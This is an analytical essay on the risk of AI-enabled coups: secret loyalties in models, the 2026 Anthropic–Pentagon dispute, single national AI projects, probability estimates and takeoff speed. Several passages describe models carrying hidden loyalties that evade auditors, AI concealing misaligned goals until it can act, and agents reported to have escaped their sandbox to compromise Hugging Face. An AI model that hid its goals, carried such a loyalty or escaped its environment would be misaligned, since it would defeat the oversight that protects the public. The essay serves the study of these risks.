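Company leaders are also better placed than a president to create one, because they run the organisation that trains the model. A president would have to involve people at the company, any of whom could expose him. He would be taking this risk for something he might get openly, and perhaps without breaking the law until he gave an illegal order.

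In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. Researchers had already trained models to deceive users about their aims, but the deception was crude and easy to discover, and the training took a lot of technical work. More capable AI could do this work itself, leaving fewer human witnesses, and the resulting loyalty could be far harder to detect. Detection methods will also improve, and it is unclear whether concealment or detection will improve more. A company with much better AI than its auditors have would have an advantage in hiding things from them.

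The risk of discovery is still a serious deterrent. A model with a hidden loyalty is lasting evidence that someone may examine years later with better tools, whereas a general who sounds out a colleague about a coup can later deny the conversation. If investigators found one such model, they would examine all the company's others. The loyalty also has to stay hidden until the plotter uses it. If the chance of discovery were 20 percent a year, the loyalty would have about a one in three chance of staying hidden for five years, but an 89 percent chance of staying hidden for six months. The leaders of a successful AI company are already rich and influential, and many of them would not risk prison for a one in three chance, but an 89 percent chance would be much more tempting.

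### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US government and a leading AI company fought publicly over who decides how the military may use a model. Court records show what each side wanted and how much power it had over the other, which makes the dispute a useful case even though nobody accused either side of planning a coup.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions and could not see directly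 how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

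The department held that the military answers to elected leaders, not to its suppliers. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports linked this to the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the department, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company did not object to that use.

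Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) made a good case for the government. He argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. His argument deserves serious consideration from anyone worried about a coup by a company, since Anthropic is unelected. But it depends on the operations being lawful, and in practice the executive branch decides that until a court disagrees.

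On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

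The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Several agencies began cutting off access within hours. On 3 March Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, but the following morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

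Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case concerns sabotage by an adversary, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything. Michael had warned of hidden backdoors and a mid-operation shutdown, but by the time of the ruling the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

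The federal appeals court in Washington considered the label under a 2018 procurement law. In April it declined to suspend the label, weighing what it saw as a contained financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled for the government by two votes to one. The majority found the label reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail.

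Bot Mutiny describes the judges' reasoning in more detail. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law, even without a bad motive, if it may manipulate a product in ways that deny the military its use. Anthropic could not turn Claude off remotely, but it used training to shape how each new version behaved. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive acts but not a company openly enforcing restrictions the government disliked. She also warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing and being labelled a threat.

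On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December the request was still pending and the label under the 2018 law remained in force.

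By then the department had largely moved away from Anthropic. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). Vincent reported in September that the transfer of classified work was almost complete (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Other parts of the government were friendlier to Anthropic. White House officials had discussed working with the company on Mythos in April, but a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

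The government's strongest leverage was that it could buy AI from other companies. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Competition between AI companies makes it harder for any of them to dominate the state, but it also means that one company's refusal cannot hold back a determined president for long. Only a refusal by most of the leading companies would stop him, and their executives know from what happened to Anthropic that refusing may hurt their companies.

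The appeals court's reasoning could also affect AI built to refuse illegal orders. If a government can treat a supplier as a risk for restricting military uses, it might do the same to a supplier whose model is trained to refuse some of the president's commands. A court could well distinguish the two cases, because the department asked only for lawful uses and a coup is not lawful. But a company might train a more obedient model rather than risk losing that argument in court.

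The courts did partly restrain the executive. The government complied when Lin suspended the wider measures in March, and it was still complying when she issued her final ruling five months later. A president willing to ignore judges would have been much harder to resist, particularly since the limits Anthropic fought for were contract terms it could not enforce.

### Should there be a single national project?

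If the government had owned the project that built Claude, the president could have replaced Amodei as its head. A congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI, which would bring the best researchers and chips together under government control. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) examines whether the United States and its allies should do this.

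A single project could pool computing power and would give spies fewer targets. It would also end the race between Western companies, so its managers could delay a model that seemed unsafe without losing customers to a competitor. The effect on the race with China is much harder to predict. A larger American lead might weaken the incentive to race, or it might frighten China into speeding up.

The main argument against merging AI developers into one project is that it would concentrate power. When there are several developers, each has people who understand the technology well enough to notice if another is doing something strange, and a government that wants something improper has to find a company willing to provide it. In a single secret project, a handful of people would decide what the AI was loyal to and who could use it. Harry Truman, who was vice president for almost three months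 in 1945, knew next to nothing about the atomic bomb until he became president, and legislators trying to oversee a secret AI project could easily know as little.

The president might not be the one to benefit. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the director of an American national AI project replaces its researchers with AI that answers to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse his work, so he makes all later systems secretly loyal to himself. The military deploys them because nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect the hidden loyalty, and he eventually uses them to overthrow the president.

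Critics who favour a single project are often more worried about misaligned AI than about coups. Every project that builds superintelligence is another opportunity to get alignment wrong. If each of five projects had an independent 10 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. The risks would not be independent, however, because developers use similar methods and hire one another's staff. If one project's approach worked, the others' would probably work too, so the figure would lie between 10 and 41 percent. A single project would still have the lower risk in this example, as long as it was at least as careful as the companies it replaced.

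People also disagree about whether merging AI projects would speed up development. Pooling chips should make a project faster, but a government bureaucracy without competitors might be much slower than private companies. Some critics expect it to be slower and see that as an advantage of merging, since it would leave more time for safety work. The security benefit of merging depends on how many projects a government could protect well. If it could guard four or five companies almost as well as one laboratory, merging them would add little security.

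Forethought is very unsure whether merging AI projects into one would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. It therefore advises people to work on making either arrangement safer instead of campaigning for a single project. Its later report on coups is firmer, and recommends against centralising unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

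If we consider only the risk of a coup, the case against a single project seems strong. A single project would make a takeover by the leaders of a private company less likely, but the government can already watch such companies and arrest their executives. It would also remove the outside developers who might notice a head of government's attempt to seize power or refuse to help with it. Someone who thinks that racing companies are very likely to build a misaligned superintelligence could still favor a single project, but they would have to trust whoever ran it.

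A project shared by several governments might avoid part of the problem, because no single leader could change the AI's instructions. *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) explores the idea, but Forethought does not plan to take most of that work further. To join, the leading country would have to give up sole control of its most valuable technology, and its head of government, who might have the most to gain from keeping that control, would have to agree.

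## How likely is it? The estimates and their assumptions

In a July 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States in the next thirty years was "10% or something." Based only on existing political trends, without AI, he would say around 2 percent, so he thinks AI makes a coup about five times as likely.

The published estimates cover different events, periods and conditions, and they all depend heavily on personal judgement. Forethought calls the risk of a coup comparable in importance to AI takeover but gives no probability. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* gives none because its author is uncertain how large the risk is.

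### Where Davidson's 10 percent comes from

On the AXRP podcast in August 2025, Davidson again put the risk of a coup in the United States at 10 percent, this time without specifying a time period. He called the number "very made up" and said it was about the same as his probability of AI takeover.

He then explained roughly how he reached his estimate. He considers some of the necessary steps fairly likely. He thinks very few companies will probably develop superintelligence. The government could take control of how it is used, but otherwise power will stay with company leaders who face few effective checks. Those leaders will probably want a bit more influence than they have.

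Two further steps seem less likely. Someone would have to decide to do something egregious, such as building a secret loyalty into an AI, before the world had put checks in place. The plan would also have to work, which requires the loyalty to spread through complicated military systems and the AI to have no hidden goals of its own. Davidson suggested 40 percent for each step, which gives 16 percent for both, so an overall estimate of 10 percent requires the earlier steps to have a combined chance of a little over 60 percent.

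While explaining this, he began to think the total should be higher, perhaps the sum of the two chances, because a company and a president are separate routes to a coup. If each route had a 10 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one coup would be 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. But both routes need very capable AI, so they would tend to become possible together, and the total would be between 10 and 19 percent.

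Davidson's two difficult steps also apply much more to a company than to a president. A president would not need to hide the AI's loyalty, but he would still have to get the army to adopt the AI and then give an illegal order. Davidson did not estimate how likely the president's steps are to succeed.

On The Cognitive Revolution he gave political reasons instead. He expected AI to improve quickly, saw no interest in the United States in regulating AI companies, and thought the country was doing poorly at constraining its president. He also suggested watching, among other things, the gap between the best models and the ones the public can use, the safeguards on automated government and military systems, and how much Congress and the courts know about dangerous uses of AI. He expected many of these to get worse by default. But he has no formula for turning them into a probability, and someone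 who agreed with all his observations could still reasonably estimate 3 percent or 25 percent.

On AXRP, Davidson called an executive coup in China and Russia "worryingly likely" but gave no figure. Their leaders have already taken at least half the steps toward one.

### The risk in a single year

Suppose the risk is the same every year. If the annual risk is *r*, the chance of getting through thirty years without a coup is (1 − *r*)³⁰. For a thirty-year risk of 10 percent, that chance has to be 0.90, so

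*r* = 1 − 0.90^(1/30) ≈ 0.35 percent.

A thirty-year risk of 2 percent is about 0.07 percent a year. Successful military coups since 1950 have been much more common, at about 2 per 100 country-years worldwide.

The lower figure fits the history of rich democracies quite well. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* cites political scientist Adam Przeworski's finding that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 (about $14,000 per person in today's dollars) has ever fallen. The United States is roughly six times as rich as that. In a 1997 article, Przeworski and Fernando Limongi counted 736 country-years of democracy above this level between 1950 and 1990, and no collapses. The post expresses doubt about the rule because of Turkey. If there have been about a thousand more such country-years since 1990, and Turkey counts as the one failure, the rate is roughly 1 in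 1,700, or 0.06 percent a year.

This is good evidence that a coup in the United States would be very unlikely without AI. It is much weaker evidence about the other eight points of Davidson's estimate, because the government of every country in the count depended on human soldiers and officials.

The constant rate also describes the danger from AI poorly. Davidson thinks this danger will probably emerge and be resolved one way or the other within four years, perhaps without an election in between. If the government and the army were by then run by AI systems that obeyed the law and guarded the balance of power, he thinks a coup could become impossible unless most people wanted one.

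To see how much this matters, keep the 2 percent spread evenly over thirty years and put the rest of the 10 percent into four dangerous years. The annual risk is then about 2.2 percent in those four years and 0.07 percent in all the others. The risk over the next five years depends almost entirely on when the four years come:

| Pattern of risk | Risk over the first 5 years | Risk over 30 years |
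|---|---|---|
| The same every year | 1.7% | 10% |
| Four dangerous years, all within the first five | 8.5% | 10% |
| Four dangerous years, all after the first five | 0.3% | 10% |

Davidson had no number ready when the interviewer asked about the risk of a coup within five years. "It's really tough," he said. He would see no risk on that timescale if AI could not speed up its own development. But he could not rule out that AI research would be automated in three years, that a few people would control superintelligence in four, and that robot soldiers or political capture would follow a year later. Counting from July 2025, that would put the coup in about 2030.

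Assuming a constant rate can also make years without a coup look more reassuring than they are. If ten years pass without one because AI that could replace soldiers and officials has not arrived, the dangerous years are still to come.

### Fewer than 25 people in control of the future

A higher figure appeared in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong user nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. It combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide.

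Most of the risk involves a head of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 percent. nonplus considers these routes less likely mainly because a government could notice the company's growing power and step in.

That reasoning seems right as long as the government notices in time. But Hadshar writes in *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* that researchers still disagree about whether company leaders or heads of state are the main danger.

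The 23 percent is not an estimate of the risk of a coup. It includes cases where China's leader wins the AI race and goes on to dominate the world, and he might never have to seize power illegally at home, since he already has it. It also leaves out some coups, such as one where a president takes over the United States but never controls the rest of the world, and so doesn't control humanity's future.

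The two conditions also make the figure look larger. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that superintelligence arrives this century, and a 60 percent chance that developers then solve alignment. The chance that both happen and a tiny group ends up in control is 0.8 × 0.6 × 23 percent, or about 11 percent. If two thirds of this came from coups in the United States, they would account for about 7 percent. These inputs are invented, and the calculation leaves out coups in worlds where alignment fails. But it shows that someone could accept both 23 percent for the whole world and roughly Davidson's 10 percent for the United States.

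### A simulation that puts the risk above one half

The highest estimate comes from *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a post from March 2026, which gives a 55 to 65 percent chance of "stable autocracy or functional equivalent" within twenty years. Under the post's definition, which includes power gained legally, ten or fewer entities control more than 60 percent of the world's effective economic power, and their control is self-reinforcing and cannot be reversed by ordinary democratic means.

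The author built a simulation of a race between AI companies and the public's reaction to them. The companies' share of power grows with their technical lead, their market share and the value of the labour they replace. Public alarm follows job losses by about a year and a half, and legislators respond about two and a half years after that. Meanwhile, the companies spend more on lobbying, which weakens the laws. The simulation multiplies the strength of the laws by the fraction that lobbying has not undermined. For example, if legislators pass laws at half strength and lobbying undermines 90 percent of their effect, the remaining restraint is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percent of full strength.

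In the runs the author reports, this restraint is below 8 percent by the time the companies reach 60 percent of economic power. They reach that share around 2031, 2038 or 2041, depending on how fast AI replaces workers. The chance to intervene ends around 2027.

This result depends largely on the part about lobbying, which the author admits has the least evidence behind it. That part relies on figures such as a sevenfold rise in OpenAI's lobbying spending between 2023 and 2024. A company that has just started lobbying can easily multiply its spending by seven, but not year after year, and spending is not the same as influence. The simulation also treats the leading AI companies as a fairly unified group. The author calls the rivalry between the United States and China the strongest empirical objection to the model.

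The definition is also a problem because it doesn't make clear which entities count. If countries do, the numerical part was met long ago, since the ten largest national economies already produce more than 60 percent of the world's output. If only companies count, it is far from being met, because no company earns even 1 percent of world GDP today.

The simulation does not produce the 55 to 65 percent either. It produces dates, and the author chose the probability afterwards. The author also gives 15 percent to competing autocracies, 10 percent to a sudden public awakening, 10 percent to physical limits on AI and 15 percent to successful early reform. Together with the main estimate these add up to between 105 and 115 percent, so some of them must overlap or some must be too high. The author calls the numbers rough and probably overconfident. (LessWrong rejected the post automatically under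 its rule against work written with language models, which says little about whether the argument is right.)

The post makes a good point about timing. In earlier struggles with powerful companies, people organised while they could still strike or boycott. If the mass unemployment that alarms people also takes away the value of their labour, they may lose their leverage just as they start to want it. This is a reason to worry about the slower routes to concentrated power, but it does not justify a probability above one half.

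### How timelines enter the estimate

The dangerous years cannot begin until AI is capable enough, so any estimate of the total risk includes a guess about when that will be. The calculation adds up the possible arrival periods:

total risk = sum over periods of (chance that AI arrives in the period × chance of a coup if it does).

Suppose that early arrival carries a 12 percent risk of a coup, and that late arrival carries 6 percent because legislatures have had longer to prepare. Both numbers are invented. Someone who thinks early arrival has a 60 percent chance gets

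0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 6 = 9.6 percent.

With a 30 percent chance of early arrival, the total is 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 6, or 7.8 percent. Halving the chance of early arrival lowers the total by less than two points. Even if early arrival were certain, the total would be only 12 percent.

Timelines affect the overall risk of a coup only to the extent that the risk differs between early and late arrival of advanced AI. If a coup is equally likely in both cases, a new forecast changes when the danger comes but not how large it is. Late arrival could be more dangerous, for instance if democratic backsliding had already weakened the courts by then. People who agree about timelines can therefore disagree about whether shorter ones would make a coup more likely.

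Davidson's thirty-year period ends in 2055, so a coup after that does not count. Suppose the risk of a coup is 12 percent if AI arrives early and 6 percent if it arrives late. If someone gives a 60 percent chance to early arrival, 20 percent to late arrival and 20 percent to arrival after 2055, the thirty-year risk is 0.6 × 12 + 0.2 × 6, or 8.4 percent. Moving the last 20 percent to before 2055 would raise this figure even if AI had become no more dangerous.

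### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its timelines sharply on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with AI at this level would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

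Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR thinks that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration comes from AI. Lifland and colleagues work out from this that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

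| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that AI company staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the factor of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

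The four methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because they rely heavily on recent data from one company. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were anywhere between 1.3 and 3. It published quickly because of the urgency and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

Its earlier forecasts show how quickly this input can change. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident. At that point Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50 percent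 chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Even his version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance that progress would be sped up by a factor of 1.7 by November.

The new forecast should probably raise anyone's estimate of the chance that AI arrives early, but not by the full amount, because it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The group that made the forecast wants the industry to slow down. If the chance of no slowdown were 80 percent, a 50 percent forecast would contribute 40 percent to the estimate, plus the chance that a slowdown happens and AI still arrives that early.

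AI that can do research can't necessarily replace an army yet. Davidson notes that AI is much better at coding than at controlling robots. Superhuman AI researchers might design good robots quickly, but factories would still have to build them and the military would have to adopt them. AI that outperformed experts at office work could replace civil servants or advise a plotter sooner, but an estimate of the risk of a coup by robot soldiers might need to use an arrival date well after 2027.

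Davidson's 10 percent already accounts for some of what the November news suggests, because in July 2025 he thought there was a good chance that AI would match the top researchers within a few years. To calculate how much the news should raise his estimate, we would need the figure he would have given for early arrival alone, which he has not published.

### Comparing the estimates

Set side by side, the figures differ in almost everything:

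| Figure | Event | Place and period | Conditions | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | AI-enabled coup | United States, 30 years from 2025 | None stated | Personal judgement |
| About 10% | AI-enabled coup | United States, no period | None stated | Judgement, with two steps at about 40% |
| About 23% | Fewer than 25 people control the future | World, no deadline for taking control | Superintelligence this century, alignment solved | Gut estimates and a simple model |
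| 55–65% | At most ten entities hold over 60% of economic power | World, 20 years from 2026 | None stated | Judgement, informed by a simulation |

Averaging 10, 23 and 60 percent gives 31 percent, but that isn't the probability of any event. Converting the figures to annual risks doesn't make them comparable. Spreading 23 percent evenly over the 74 years left in the century gives about 0.35 percent a year, the same as Davidson's 10 percent over thirty years. The match is a coincidence, because one figure is about the United States and the other is about the whole world under two conditions.

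The estimates are not independent either. The same person gave both 10 percent figures, a month apart, and the 23 percent appeared in the newsletter of the institute where he works. The AI Futures Project also used a simple model of Davidson's as one of its checks on timelines. People who publish such estimates also tend to have been worried enough about the danger to study it in the first place. They may know more about it than others, but they may also overestimate it.

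The estimates can draw on decades of data on how rarely rich democracies collapse, and on some measurements of how quickly AI is improving. But there is hardly any evidence about whether a leader with the necessary AI would try to seize power, or whether the attempt would succeed, which are the two uncertain steps in Davidson's estimate. If each had a 20 percent chance instead of 40, and the earlier steps stayed the same, his total would fall from 10 percent to 2.5. At 60 percent each, it would rise to about 22. It would be hard to show that 20 or 60 percent is wrong, because no leader has ever had AI that could replace an army and a civil service.

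## How the speed of takeoff changes the risk

A fast takeoff could put a small group far ahead of everyone else before courts, voters or rival companies could respond. In a slow takeoff the group would have a smaller advantage, but the danger would last longer, and power could shift so gradually that no single step looked like a coup. Whether a slower takeoff lowers the risk depends on what people do with the extra time.

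### What a lead is worth

People usually measure a lead in AI in months. A plotter benefits from the difference in ability, though, and the same number of months can mean a small difference or an enormous one. Suppose that the capability of the best AI doubles every *D* months, and that a follower takes the same path *L* months later. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

| Capability doubles every | One-month lead | Six-month lead |
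|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.1 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 64 times |

AI capability has no natural unit, but computing power is a usable substitute if better algorithms count as extra computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that this measure grows more than thirtyfold a year, which means it doubles about every two and a half months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, which would be a factor of about seven at that rate. This lead has not let America dominate China, so a factor of seven is not decisive. If progress became ten times as fast, the same seven months would be a factor of about 400 million. Nobody knows what factor between seven and 400 million would make a lead decisive.

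The follower's seven-month lag could change. Its spies could steal the leader's models, or the leader could run into a technical limit, in which case the follower would catch up when it reached the same limit seven months later. The leader could also lengthen its lead by keeping its research secret or buying up chips.

Faster progress also widens the gap within a country between the newest model a company uses internally and the models it has released to the public. Forethought expects that once progress accelerated, a single project's AI could put more work into military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. If progress were slower, an inspector or an opposition party using a model a few months old would still have a tool nearly as good as the company's.

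Economic leads can grow in this way even if superintelligence is a long way off. Scott Alexander gives an example in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). If the American and Chinese economies started equal and grew by 150 and 100 percent a year, the American economy would be about nine times as large as the Chinese one after ten years ((2.5 / 2)^10 ≈ 9.3). A slow takeoff could still end in AI dominance, unless countries agreed to limit their growth.

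### Elections and court cases

Davidson's suggestion on The Cognitive Revolution that the danger will probably come and go within four years, without an election in between, can't be true of a full four years in the United States, which always include one presidential election and two congressional ones. It could easily be true of a shorter period. If the dangerous period began on a random date, the chances would be:

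| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of no presidential election | Chance of no federal election at all |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 88% | 75% |
| 1.5 years | 63% | 25% |
| 3 years | 25% | 0% |
| 8 years | 0% | 0% |

The real chances of a timely correction are slightly worse, because the winners take office about two months after the vote.

Davidson points out that elections also influence leaders in advance, because they try to stay popular throughout their terms. He adds that a coup would not be easy for a government even between elections. Many officials would have to take part, and AI companies would notice odd demands about how their models should behave and could make them public. This is less reassuring in a six-month takeoff, because officials would have little time to share what they had noticed. Anthropic did make its dispute with the Pentagon public in 2026, and the Pentagon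 had moved most of its classified work to other suppliers by September.

That dispute also shows how quickly courts can work. In one of Anthropic's two cases, a judge suspended most of the government's measures within about a month. In the other, the company was still waiting for a decision on a rehearing nine months after the Pentagon had labelled it a risk. In nine months, AI capability would grow by a factor of 1.7 if it doubled every year, but by a factor of 512 if it doubled every month. At the faster rate, the judges would be ruling on a system that was no longer in use.

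One disadvantage of frequent elections is that a head of government who expects to lose, and perhaps to face prosecution afterwards, has a strong reason to attempt a coup before the vote. An eight-year takeoff would include two presidential elections. But Hungarian voters needed only one election that Orbán could not control in order to remove him, and a takeoff of a few months might not include any.

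### Whether anyone still needs soldiers and officials

Soldiers and officials can refuse or report an illegal order until AI can fully replace them, and a slower takeoff could postpone that point. Until then, if a plotter seized the capital with a limited force of drones, the regular army might take it back. Davidson thinks such a coup would probably need further help, such as a sitting president who pressed the army not to intervene.

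However, it matters which part of AI development is slow. Takeoff begins with roughly human-level AI, which could already do much of a ministry's work. Slowing the progress from that level to superintelligence would therefore not keep the ministry's officials in their jobs.

The best example is *AI 2040*, a proposal published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, development pauses in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top human experts. By 2036–37, only 8 percent of Americans still have paid work. A general strike would therefore have lost most of its force several years before superintelligence arrived, so Plan A has to protect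 people in other ways, mainly by spreading AI widely.

People's refusal to help with a coup is most effective before AI can do their work, so later arrival of such AI would preserve this check better than a slower takeoff would. A slower takeoff would still help in the army if robots lagged well behind software.

Davidson also describes a hopeful scenario that depends on the order of events. In it, today's checks are good enough to prevent the most egregious abuses, and governments and companies then hand much of their work to AI systems that follow the law and report suspicious activity. These systems, which are harder to intimidate than people, are in place by the time progress becomes very fast. Ministries would have to automate their work before AI companies automate AI research. Kokotajlo complains that the companies are instead "automating their own jobs first".

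If takeoff came while most soldiers and officials were still human, a leader could not rely on a robot army to seize power. But a leader or company with exclusive access to advanced AI could still use it to plan, hack or design weapons. Very fast software progress might therefore favour coups that rely on better advice and hacking, while slower progress would give a leader time to fill the army and ministries with obedient machines.

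### Defenders with comparable AI

If several companies had equally good AI, someone who wanted to use it for a coup would need the other companies to join in or fail to notice. Davidson can easily believe that one person might try to seize power, but he thinks it much less likely that the leaders of many AI companies would try together. Misaligned AI is different because companies use similar training methods, so the same fault could appear in all their systems.

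Kokotajlo argues that other companies and countries would catch up naturally if nobody let AI research accelerate out of control and everyone published their methods. AI would then become a commodity. He compares it to food, where regulators require ingredient labels and many equivalent products compete. In that world, no company would control an army of AIs so much better than everyone else's that it could manipulate elections.

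Slow progress also makes it harder to keep a secret loyalty hidden. If the chance of discovery were 20 percent a year, as in the earlier example, the loyalty would have a 72 percent chance of staying hidden through an eighteen-month takeoff but only a 17 percent chance over eight years. Auditors would probably improve over that time, but so would the methods of hiding.

### Rules that have had time to fail

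A slow takeoff would give governments more time to learn from failure. An army could buy fifty robots, discover during an exercise that they obey an illegal order, and correct the fault before buying fifty thousand. A fast takeoff would by default leave no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and some measures, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before the takeoff begins.

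Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours that today's checks and balances evolved over many centuries to work at human speeds and may not work at AI speeds. Forethought argues that once AI can improve both its own software and the chips it runs on, abilities in hacking, weapons design and political strategy might all appear at around the same time, so lawmakers could not learn from one before having to deal with the next.

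In a small example from 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment the company had set up for them and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its work on frontier models. The company could respond because the failure was visible and the agents were not strong enough to stop it from responding.

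Extra time helps much less with failures that stay hidden. Kokotajlo warns that a capable AI with the wrong goals might conceal them until it no longer had to. An AI with a secret loyalty might do the same. Years without an incident could mean that the safeguards work or that nobody has yet signaled the AI to act.

### What drives the takeoff

Speed also affects who benefits. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or runs the factories that produce more chips. An explosion could come from software alone, from software and chip design together, or from all three (a "full-stack" explosion).

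A software explosion could happen inside one company's existing data centres. It needs no new factories and few outsiders, so it could be quick and secret. By default, the three researchers expect it to concentrate power in one company or country. This kind of takeoff would most favour a company's leaders, or a head of government who had taken control of the company before it began.

Making better chips involves more people. American companies design most of the best ones, but manufacturers in Taiwan make them with Dutch machines, and any of these suppliers could refuse to help a new regime. A full-stack explosion would also need mines, power stations and many robots. The researchers expect it to spread power across many countries and industries. No company could do all this in secret, though a head of government could do a lot to direct it, because governments control land, permits and much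 of the energy supply. A country with China's industrial base would do much better in this kind of takeoff than in one that relied on software alone.

The slower kinds of takeoff would begin gradually, but the researchers think they could eventually become very fast. This could be the worst order of events for a democracy. The army would have several years to buy robots, and everyone would get the impression that things were under control. Progress would then accelerate with the robots already in the capital.

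### More years at risk

The longer a dangerous period lasts, the more chances there are for someone to attempt a coup. If the annual risk is constant and acts continuously, the total risk is

1 − exp(−annual risk × years).

If a fast takeoff lasts a year and a half and the annual risk of a coup is 8 percent, the total risk is 1 − exp(−0.08 × 1.5), or 11 percent. If a slow takeoff lasts eight years and the annual risk is 2 percent, the total risk is 1 − exp(−0.02 × 8), or 15 percent. In this example, the slow takeoff is more dangerous overall because it lasts longer, even though each year is much safer.

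The result changes if people use the time to improve their safeguards. Suppose the 2 percent falls smoothly and halves every two years. To get the total, we have to add up the changing risk over the eight years, which gives

0.02 × (2 / ln 2) × (1 − 1/16) ≈ 0.054,

and a total risk of 5 percent. The risk could also rise, for instance because a head of government keeps weakening the courts. If it doubled every four years, the total would be 29 percent.

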